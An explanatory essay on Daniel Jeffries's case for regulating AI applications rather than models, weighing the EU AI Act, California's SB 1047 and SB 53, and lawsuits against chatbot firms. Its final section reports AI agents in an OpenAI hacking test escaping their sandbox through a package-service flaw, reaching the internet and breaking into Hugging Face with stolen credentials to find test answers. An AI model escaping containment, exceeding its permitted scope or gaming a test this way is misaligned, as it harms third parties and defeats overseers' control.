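# Daniel Jeffries's proposal to regulate AI applications rather than models

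## What it means to regulate a model or an application

Daniel Jeffries is a technology writer and company founder who defends open-source artificial intelligence. He argues that the law should target harmful uses of AI and the people responsible for them, and leave developers free to train and publish models. His critics want the law to place some duties on the companies that build the most capable models before anyone uses them. Both positions are called "regulating AI", which makes the disagreement easy to miss. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The bills dealt with subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems, and the media called them all "AI legislation".

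Jeffries came to the subject from open-source software. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, he recalls that he started working with Linux, the free operating system, in 1998 and joined Red Hat, a company that built its business on Linux, when it had about 1,400 employees. TWIML AI's profile *Daniel Jeffries* says he also worked at the software company Pachyderm, was Chief Intelligence Officer of Stability AI, and is now founder and CEO of Kentauros AI. Freethink's *Daniel Jeffries* also mentions his newsletter, Future History. He is managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, which AI Magazine's *AI Infrastructure Alliance* (2026) describes as a community of engineers, builders and organizations founded in 2021. He has a professional stake in open models. Stability AI became known for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, and a law that discouraged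 such releases would hurt the kind of business where he has spent much of his career.

### From the training run to the user

The developer of a model is whoever trains it and decides whether to release it. In a training run, the developer passes enormous quantities of text or images through thousands of chips for weeks or months. This adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Few companies can afford training at the largest scale, so a law aimed at this step applies to only those few, and regulators can find them without much trouble.

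Regulators can also roughly measure a training run in floating point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The usual estimate is the combined speed of the chips multiplied by the number of seconds they ran. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 400 trillion useful operations a second, so ten thousand of them would take about a month to pass 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that has legal consequences under European law.

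The developer then chooses how to give other people access to the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. Or it can post the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Jeffries usually calls such models "open source", by analogy with Linux. The analogy is loose because, as one reader objected beneath his essay, very few of these releases include the training code and data needed to build the model from scratch. At this step the law can still regulate the developer, and can require tests, a public report or even a permit before release.

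Suppose next that a software company wants a tool for ranking job applicants. It fine-tunes the model by training it further on résumés and past hiring decisions, at a small part of the original cost. If the model is hosted, the company does this through the developer's service and on the developer's terms. If the company has downloaded the weights, it needs nobody's consent, and neither does a person who fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. If lawmakers treated every fine-tuner as a new developer, a hobbyist would have the same obligations as a large laboratory. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules instead counts fine-tuners as new developers only if they use more than one third of the original training compute. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below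 it. Even a fine-tuner who exceeds the threshold has to document only the changes.

The company sells its tool to an employer, who uses it to sort job applications. Both are deployers because they use the model in a product or a decision, and a law can require them to check for bias, keep a person in charge of the outcome or tell applicants how the tool is used. The user is at the end of the chain, and may be the employer's recruiter or, with a different AI application, a hacker. Ordinary criminal laws, such as the US federal statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, apply to hackers whether or not they used a model.

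What a developer can do about a model after release depends heavily on who holds the weights. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It could do so because it controlled the servers that held the weights. Nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have already copied. The developer of an open-weight model cannot watch for misuse on other people's machines, close their accounts or fix faults in copies it doesn't control. Any legal duty meant to change what it releases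 therefore has to take effect before publication. After that, the law can apply only to fine-tuners, deployers, users and the companies that host the copies.

### A rule for a use and a rule for a model

Use-based regulation sets rules for what AI is used for and for the people who use or deploy it. Under the European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law so far, a system for screening job applicants counts as "high-risk" because of its purpose, whether it runs on the largest model available or a small one built for the job. Whoever puts the system on the market must meet requirements meant to address bias, unreliable behavior, weak security and a lack of transparency. Those requirements don't apply when someone uses the same model to draft a birthday speech.

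Model-based regulation applies to training or releasing a model, often above a threshold of computing power or cost. The AI Act also has such a rule, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore carries "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has reached or will reach the threshold, which can be well before it has any customers. SB 1047, the California bill that Jeffries fought in 2024, was also model-based.

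### How the EU AI Act came to contain both

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, was almost purely a use-based law. It banned some practices, set strict requirements for high-risk uses and required disclosure for certain low-risk ones. The Commission estimated that no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would count as high-risk. A company that only supplied a pre-trained model had no obligation beyond cooperating with the firm building a product on it. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, the drafters mostly had in mind narrow models trained for one task, such as classifying images. The use of a narrow model can be inferred from the model itself.

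General-purpose models are not tied to a particular use. In the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, the Slovenian presidency proposed leaving them out of the AI Act altogether. The French presidency then proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that ended up in high-risk uses. The Council settled its position on December 6, 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, and still covered general-purpose systems only for high-risk uses. A model developer could avoid the requirements by ruling those uses out in its terms of service.

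The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, after it had had half a year to consider ChatGPT. The position put duties on developers of "foundation models", the term then used for large models that others build on. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable harm to health, rights, the environment and democratic government, and to involve independent experts. The Parliament also added to the list of high-risk uses, including the recommendation systems of the largest platforms. Jeffries complained that the Act put social media algorithms in the same class as self-driving cars. That was a fair description of the Parliament's text, but the final Act dropped those systems from the list. His complaint is also about how lawmakers classified uses, a dispute that will arise under any AI law organized by use.

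The agreement of December 8, 2023 kept the use-based classes and added two layers of duties for models. The lower layer covers general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission now counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Developers of these models (the Act calls them "providers") must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The upper layer covers models with systemic risk. Their developers must also test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. The Commission can place a model in the upper layer even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer of a model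 above that threshold can argue that it does not belong there.

Negotiators had considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, and the one they chose is a rough proxy. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* pointed out that some smaller models with better training data already outperformed larger ones in 2023, so any fixed threshold would become outdated. It also found the relation between "high-impact capabilities" and "systemic risks" unclear. Both criticisms seem right, and the Commission's power to adjust the threshold addresses only the first. The paper nevertheless rejected the claim that the model duties abandoned the Act's original risk-based approach, because a systemic risk is by nature not confined to one application. This history is relevant to weighing Jeffries's proposal because European lawmakers began with an approach close to his and added duties for models once they faced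 products whose uses nobody could list in advance.

Open-weight models get a partial exemption. According to the European Commission, their developers may skip the technical documentation, the information for companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, the appointment of a European representative. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model for free. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer who gives away a model above 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as one who sells access to it. It is hard to see how some of those duties would work. Protecting a model against theft means little once its developer has offered it to everyone, and correcting a fault after a serious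 incident is difficult when other people have their own copies.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The main dates are now as follows.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Commission enforcement of those duties, including fines | August 2, 2026 |
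| Added ban on "nudification" apps | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The high-risk rules, the largest use-based part of the Act, were due in August 2026 for stand-alone uses like hiring but have been delayed, while the model duties are already in force. The European Union said the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that should check compliance weren't ready in time. The delay suggests that supervising many kinds of use across 27 countries takes more administrative work than supervising a small number of model developers from Brussels. It doesn't discredit use-based law in general, because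 the Act's bans also target uses and have applied since early 2025.

### The United States in late 2026

The United States has no comparable federal statute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The revenue test brings the law closer to entity-based regulation, which applies to companies. The law does not require developers to seek approval before releasing a model.

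At the federal level, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. One section is purely use-based, telling the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Another section, which concerns models, sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, Anthropic received the export-control directive, and at the end of June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In August, Adam Conner concluded in an article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank, that the framework was voluntary in name only (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De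 Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The administration has not published the framework's text, and in October Conner was still asking in the legal publication Lawfare which models it covers (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, 2026).

The framework is reportedly more definite about open-weight models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, and the models companies submit for review are closed. American practice in late 2026 thus puts the most pressure on closed models, which their developers can still withdraw, and leaves alone open models that are already beyond recall.

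## Jeffries's case for regulating uses

Jeffries has set out his proposal across an essay, a long post on X, and remarks to journalists and podcast hosts. The essay, *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, is the most substantial. It evidently dates from late 2023, because it mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI announced that September, and complains about the AI Act as the European Parliament had amended it in June. Most of the essay celebrates open-source software and attacks people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and only a short passage deals with what the law should do.

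### What he asks for

Jeffries compares AI to Photoshop and kitchen knives. Photoshop is legal even though people use it to put celebrities' heads on naked bodies, and nobody bans knives because of stabbings. He rejects licenses for AI labs and slow official procedures for releasing models. Self-driving cars are different, in his view, because they can kill. He thinks their makers should assess the risks more thoroughly and meet a higher standard of interpretability, meaning that people can explain why the system did what it did. He therefore objected when European lawmakers put recommendation algorithms in the same class as self-driving cars.

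Jeffries therefore accepts duties that apply before anyone has been hurt, at least for dangerous applications, unlike people who would rely on existing law alone. He doesn't claim in the essay that existing law already covers fraud and abuse committed with AI, although he hints at it by comparing AI with knives. In July 2024 he said that "the practical legislation is on the use cases, on security", as Goldman reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). His examples were autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and criminals who clone a mother's voice to cheat her child out of $5,000. The last is already fraud, so he may think that fraud law needs an addition, but he didn't say what.

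He also discussed autonomous weapons on the Regulating AI podcast. The summary of the episode, *A Vision for a Balanced AI Future with Daniel Jeffries*, lists the need for rules in areas that governments have exempted and for rules tailored to each industry and use. He would go further on weapons than the European Union, whose AI Act excludes military systems.

Jeffries leaves out most of the design. He doesn't say who would decide which applications are dangerous, what a risk assessment must contain, or whether an official must approve it. He also doesn't say who should pay when a car crashes because of a fault in a model that the carmaker got from another company. The podcast summary mentions the difficulty of assigning responsibility but gives no solution. His interpretability requirement raises the same problem of dividing responsibility between companies. A carmaker can examine an open-weight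 model itself, which helps his case for openness. If the developer keeps the weights private, the carmaker needs the developer's cooperation, so a rule about cars may have to include a duty for the developer.

Another post from late 2023 apparently contained more of a plan. George Anadiotis (2023) replied to it in *Balancing AI Innovation & Regulation* and credited Jeffries with "a simple framework for regulation". Anadiotis doesn't list the framework's rules, but he mentions that Jeffries had pointed out that there is little regulation of surveillance.

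Jeffries's 2025 Freethink essay, *Technophobia has a body count*, gives a general standard for regulation but no further details about AI. He writes that regulation works when it creates "minor speed bumps" and demands proof of harm first. He argues that people make technology safe by building, testing and breaking it, never "by outlawing the lab itself". The essay is mainly about the benefits people lose when a technology arrives late or not at all. For example, the United States did not begin building any new nuclear reactors between 1977 and 2013, and Jeffries says that pollution from fossil-fuel power kills at least 1.1 million people a year worldwide.

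These examples are a good argument against excessive caution, but they don't show that the law should regulate applications instead of models. American regulators license particular reactors, and governments approve particular crops, such as Golden Rice, which scientists modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency and which Jeffries says activists delayed for years. Those rules govern applications, and he considers them disastrous. President Bush's 2001 limits on stem-cell funding and the Trump administration's cuts to trials of an mRNA vaccine against HIV fit his case better, because both affected research that could lead to many treatments. He also praises aviation for its safety, with one passenger injury for every 15 billion miles flown in 2022. Aviation regulators must certify an aircraft design before it enters service. They also certify engines separately, even though the same engine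 can power several kinds of aircraft, which makes an engine at least as similar to a general-purpose model as a kitchen knife is.

### His reasons for leaving models alone

Jeffries first argues that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general tool. His evidence is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's biggest fear was political disinformation, but the most common misuse was advertising spam. The company also hadn't expected people to write software with GPT-3. Jeffries concludes that people who try to imagine every problem behind closed doors will prepare for the wrong ones.

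OpenAI guessed wrong about what people would do, but a developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack without predicting how many people will ask for it. The example is therefore a good reason not to hold developers responsible for everything people do with their models, but a weaker reason not to make them test for a few named dangers. It is also a problem for use-based law, because lawmakers who list dangerous uses have to make predictions too, as the history of the AI Act shows.

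Jeffries's argument about liability also starts from the premise that a developer can neither foresee nor control what others do with its model. If the law makes the developer responsible for every use, he argues, it takes on unlimited risk. No sensible company would then release a powerful model, and the public would lose the benefits. Anadiotis's reply on HackerNoon opens with Jeffries's question of what developer would take such a risk. The reasoning is sound if liability is unlimited, but lawmakers can limit it to severe harms or to careless developers, so the strength of the argument depends on the terms of the actual bill.

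Jeffries also argues that developers find faults through public use. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, users tricked it, attacked it and posted its mistakes online, and the company used what it learned to improve the model and its safeguards. Jeffries says OpenAI could not have learned as much from a decade of private testing. He is probably right about the value of real users, but ChatGPT and GPT-3 both ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. The company could see the spam because customers sent their requests to it, and it could correct ChatGPT for everyone at once. Both examples support letting the public use a model, which a company can do without releasing the weights.

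He also argues for publishing the weights so that outsiders can study them. He notes that the best encryption methods are public so that mathematicians everywhere can look for flaws. Open models do give researchers more to work with. But encryption stays safe after publication because each user keeps a secret key. An open-weight model has no equivalent secret, and someone who finds a way around its safeguards can use that method on a copy the developer cannot recall.

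His remaining argument is about power. If lawmakers trust only a few companies with advanced AI, he says, they will protect those companies from competitors, and the companies won't deserve the trust for long, because employees leave, owners change and hackers break in. His example is Equifax, a credit bureau that leaked the personal data of about half the US population and is still in business. This is a serious objection to any scheme that assumes closed models will stay closed. Keeping a model closed is still different from publishing it, since a company can prevent a theft, while publication gives everyone the weights by design.

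Interconnects' *Why I build open language models* (2024) said that most arguments for open AI feel like "damage control" and named Jeffries's newsletter as one of the exceptions, linking to his essay *Open Weights, Open Society, Open Future*. It added that regulators can examine an open model themselves instead of depending on the access a company chooses to give them, a practical benefit that Jeffries could use in his argument.

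### Should a model inherit the duties of its uses?

Anadiotis accepts much of this but thinks that Jeffries's line between models and uses leaves a gap. If the law regulates surveillance systems, a company that trains a model specially for surveillance has to comply, but a company whose general model can do the same job does not. In his HackerNoon article, Anadiotis proposes that a model that can "directly" power a regulated use should have to meet the same requirements as that use. This would cover a model that recognizes faces, connects to the camera and the database, and automates the watching, but not a camera or a database, because people still make the decisions. He would apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as traceability and robustness, to all models that qualify, including open ones.

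The word "directly" is too weak a limit, because general models now read images, operate other software and write the code needed to connect to it. The same model can monitor a shop, rank job applicants and assess a loan, so its developer would take on the duties for almost every regulated use, including uses that its customers never try. Some of those duties also make little sense for a developer. Whether a hiring tool is biased depends partly on the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the scores, none of which the developer knows when it finishes training.

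The gap is also smaller than Anadiotis suggests. Under a use-based law, whoever turns a general model into a surveillance system takes on the duties for surveillance, just as they would with a specialized model. They may lack information about how the model was trained and where it fails. Anadiotis is more convincing when he says developers could provide this information without excessive cost. Requiring them to do so would burden them much less than treating every capable model as a high-risk system, and it would make Jeffries's rules for applications easier to follow.

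### Jeffries against SB 1047

Jeffries tested these arguments in public on California's SB 1047, a bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced in 2024. The state Senate passed it that May by 32 votes to 1. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a threshold of computing power. Developers would have had to test them, prepare for safety incidents, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to Creative Collaboration's *From sci-fi to state law* (2024), which reprints an Ars Technica article, this meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. Among prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed it.

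On May 26, 2024, Jeffries wrote on X that the bill was meant to reserve advanced AI for a few companies under a special agency, destroy open-source AI, and make developers liable forever for any crime committed with their models. He quoted two passages as proof.

The first passage required developers to be able to perform a "full shutdown" of a model, defined as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Jeffries called this a de facto ban on advanced open models, since no developer can switch off copies on strangers' machines. His reading was reasonable on the wording he quoted, because the drafters wrote "a person" rather than "the developer", and every copy is in some person's possession.

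Lawmakers later closed this gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reports that amendments limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". In the final text, a full shutdown covered only training and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so a developer would not have had to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the "kill switch" among the provisions that opponents had misrepresented. That charge is fair against anyone who repeated the objection after the amendment, but less fair against what Jeffries wrote in May. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, law professor Mark Lemley acknowledged that changes had reduced the harm to open source but still expected compliance to be a significant burden.

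His second passage came from the definition of a "hazardous capability", which included capabilities that appeared only after fine-tuning by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". Jeffries took this to mean that the original developer is liable if someone else fine-tunes a model into something dangerous. But the passage was about what developers had to count when they assessed a model. If experts could bring out a dangerous ability with some extra training, the developer could not call the model harmless on the grounds that the ability was hidden at first. Liability depended on other parts of the bill.

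Those other parts still gave him some reason to worry. The duties covered a model and its derivatives, including versions modified after training, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Under an amendment, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model, and used enough computing power, became the developer of the new version and took over responsibility for it. Below that threshold, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that the modified model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Most fine-tuning costs far less than $10 million, including training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A company that wanted to publish its weights would therefore have had to consider how strangers could cheaply modify them. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit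 open-weight AI models* describes the fear that this liability would discourage companies like Meta from releasing models that many startups depend on. Wiener replied that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down.

Jeffries was wrong that the bill would create endless liability for any crime. In a public letter that Goldman quotes, Wiener said the state's attorney general could sue only if a developer had failed to evaluate a model or reduce catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe then occurred. The $5,000 voice-cloning scam that worried Jeffries would have fallen far below the bill's $500 million damage threshold. He was closer to the truth about "forever", because copies of a published model can circulate for years, and a developer could be sued long after release for having released it carelessly. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, which opposed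 even the amended bill, quotes a more careful version of the complaint from Representative Zoe Lofgren, who said the bill would hurt open-source development "by applying liability to downstream use".

The bill also did not give a few companies the exclusive right to build advanced AI, and it created no license. Developers would have certified their own compliance to a new state office, which lawmakers removed from the final version. Large companies were among the bill's opponents, which counts against Jeffries's suspicion that they wanted it as protection from competitors. Rules can still favor big companies that dislike them, however, because those companies can more easily afford lawyers and auditors. In Goldman's article, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable but objected that the drafters had overlooked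 the public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers that also train models.

By July, Jeffries had read every version of the bill, and he told Goldman that "the essence of the bill remains the same". He complained that developers had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, that officials could change the thresholds overnight and that the standards were vague. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake in a safety report would not have been a crime. Lawmakers also dropped the criminal penalty in August. The final bill let a state agency change the computing power threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed in the statute. His complaint about vagueness was the strongest. The bill named several catastrophic harms and also covered other "grave harms" of comparable severity, and nobody could say in advance what level of risk a court would find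 unreasonable. Courts decide similar questions in ordinary negligence cases, but they have had a long time to work out what counts as reasonable care for drivers and doctors.

Jeffries also argued against the bill on the basis of its supporters' motives. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety had helped draft the bill, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, considered human extinction through AI likely. Jeffries told Ars Technica that nobody could start from that premise and "create a sane, sound, ‘light touch’ safety bill", according to Creative Collaboration's reprint. In a 2023 essay, he had dismissed all estimates of the chance of extinction as made up. He is right that no statistical model produces those numbers. But most of the harms the bill named, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, require a human criminal, not a machine that rebels, so a reader can reject Hendrycks's forecast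 and still want developers to test for them.

Wiener also answered the demand for laws about uses, telling Goldman that "You can't do everything in one bill". Other bills before the California legislature dealt with algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and AI-generated revenge porn. Jeffries treated rules for uses as the alternative to rules for models, but the legislature was considering both.

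### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, partly for a reason that resembled Jeffries's argument. He objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

But Newsom's other main reason for the veto was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A legislature that shared this concern might regulate more models, including cheap ones that hobbyists and startups publish. Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which seems to conflict with Jeffries's demand for proof of harm before regulating. Exactly a year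 after the veto, he signed SB 53, which leaves out SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements.

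## Whether use-based law reaches the harms AI does

Jeffries hasn't said which laws would deal with most of the harm people do with AI. Matt Perault of the investment firm a16z fills in some of the detail in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He argues that the laws against fraud, discrimination, deceptive business practices and anticompetitive conduct contain no exception for AI, so governments can already enforce them against anyone who breaks them with a model. He adds that prosecutors may need technical training and agencies may need to share information. He thinks new laws should respond to evidence of a risk, and that their benefits should exceed their costs, including any harm to competition. Perault compares models with the protocols that carry web pages and email, which lawmakers left alone while regulating the browsers and websites that people built on them.

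Perault's firm has money at stake because it manages funds that invest in technology companies. He worries most about "Little Tech", the startups that compete with large platforms. He says they can't spare the lawyers and engineers that rules for models would require, but he doesn't estimate the cost.

Andrew Ng made a similar argument against SB 1047. Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. Regulators can judge whether a blender is safe, but not from the motor alone. A later letter, *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, gives a better example from AI itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has banned fake product reviews. Ng doubts that any developer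 could train a model to refuse to write them, because an honest customer and a spammer may ask for the same text and differ only in how they use it.

The motor comparison leaves out defects. A manufacturer can be liable if its motor overheats and sets fire to a well-designed blender, even though it isn't liable when someone uses its motor in a bomb. The case for use-based law is therefore strongest if its supporters accept that developers should be liable for their own faults, and argue that ordinary law already makes them liable.

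### A cloned voice

Suppose a criminal commits the fraud that worried Jeffries, cloning a mother's voice to cheat her child out of $5,000. He takes a minute of her speech from an online video and uploads it to a commercial voice-cloning service, which runs a speech model that another company developed.

A criminal who uses an AI model in a phone or online scam has committed wire fraud. Prosecutors must show that he knowingly took part in a scheme to get money by deception and used the phone or the internet to carry it out, but they don't have to prove anything about the model. Their main difficulty is finding him, especially if he is abroad, and few police forces will spend months looking for someone who stole $5,000.

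The service is easier to find but harder to hold responsible. To convict it of helping with the fraud, prosecutors would have to show that it knew about the scheme and meant to assist. A civil case under consumer-protection law is more realistic. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* points out that legislators wrote it broadly enough to cover new kinds of deception. The state would still need evidence that the service itself did something wrong, such as advertising that it checked speakers' consent when it didn't, or keeping an account open after repeated reports of fraud. The FTC also has a rule against impersonation, but it covers impersonation of governments and businesses, not of a private person such as a mother. In September 2026 the agency asked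 for comments on updating the rule, according to Newsroom America, but it was concerned with advertising systems that help scammers find victims.

The developer would probably owe nothing. The child would have to show that the model was defective or the developer careless, and that this caused the loss. But the model copied a voice accurately, as its developer designed it to do. American courts are also generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in product cases. The answer might change if the developer had advertised the model for impersonating people.

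This division of responsibility seems reasonable, because the service received the recording and could have asked for proof of consent, while the developer never saw the recording. But general law may not require the service to ask before anyone loses money. Lawmakers could add that requirement with a rule for voice cloning, without regulating the training of speech models. A company that both develops the model and runs the service would have the service's duties anyway.

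### Rules for intimate images

The US Congress has adopted a rule of this kind for intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images of people without their consent, whether real or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). The Act also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC began enforcing that requirement a year after the signing and opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026).

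The criminal part of the Take It Down Act has led to at least one prison sentence, the 15 years given to James Strahler of Ohio. His devices held more than 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. It is unclear how much of the sentence was due to the Act, because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 models to create over 700 images. Prosecutors could convict him without deciding which developer was at fault, and a refusal by any one developer would hardly have stopped him. But they acted only after he had harmed his victims, and experts told the station that such cases are getting harder to prosecute.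 In a separate case, the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* announced charges against two men accused of posting thousands of images.

The Act is less effective against the companies that make the images. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC sends warning letters to 12 nudify AI websites* (2026) says the sites faced penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC told them that the letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. It objected that they gave victims no way to request the removal of images on the site. A site could apparently comply by adding a removal process and keep producing images. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that Ng praised when it had passed only the Senate, would impose civil penalties for creating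 such images as well as distributing them. It would apply whether someone made the image with an AI model or by hand in Microsoft Paint.

The European Union banned nudification apps in its omnibus amendment to the AI Act. Negotiators agreed on the amendment on May 7, 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions, and the ban took effect on December 2. It is too recent to have an enforcement record.

Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology suggests that such laws are hard to draft. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block it. Masnick, a writer at the technology site Techdirt, despises nudify apps and condemns the use of Grok to undress people in images, but he considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. A general image editor can do what a nudify app does, so lawmakers who ban the tool instead of the act must decide which general products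 the ban covers, and they can end up regulating models in effect.

### General law against chatbot companies

Prosecutors and private plaintiffs have also used laws that don't mention AI. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at risk. It is suing under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law, the rules judges have developed in past cases. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). They allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others.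 OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

Private plaintiffs have turned to product liability. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The first two claims rest on strict liability, so the plaintiff must prove that a defect caused the injury but not that OpenAI was careless. Another *Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in April, alleges that GPT-4o reinforced a man's delusions and made him more dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system had picked up warning signs by August 2025. If the plaintiff can prove that, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

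All of these claims against OpenAI are allegations, and the law behind them is unsettled. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) called the arguments in one such case "untested theories", including the claim that ChatGPT in effect practices psychotherapy without a license. OpenAI both developed the models and deployed them in ChatGPT, so a ruling against it wouldn't necessarily apply to a company that published a model's weights and had no part in the chatbot that someone else built with them.

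Character.AI, an AI companion company, shows another limit of relying on lawsuits. It had faced suits over the deaths of users who were minors, and in October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). People with valid claims may have to compete with other creditors for whatever money is left. A rule that prevents harm or requires insurance depends less on the company surviving until the end of a trial.

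### The break-in at Hugging Face

Each of these cases involves a product offered to the public, but in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, did serious harm during an internal test. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

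The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to attack another company.

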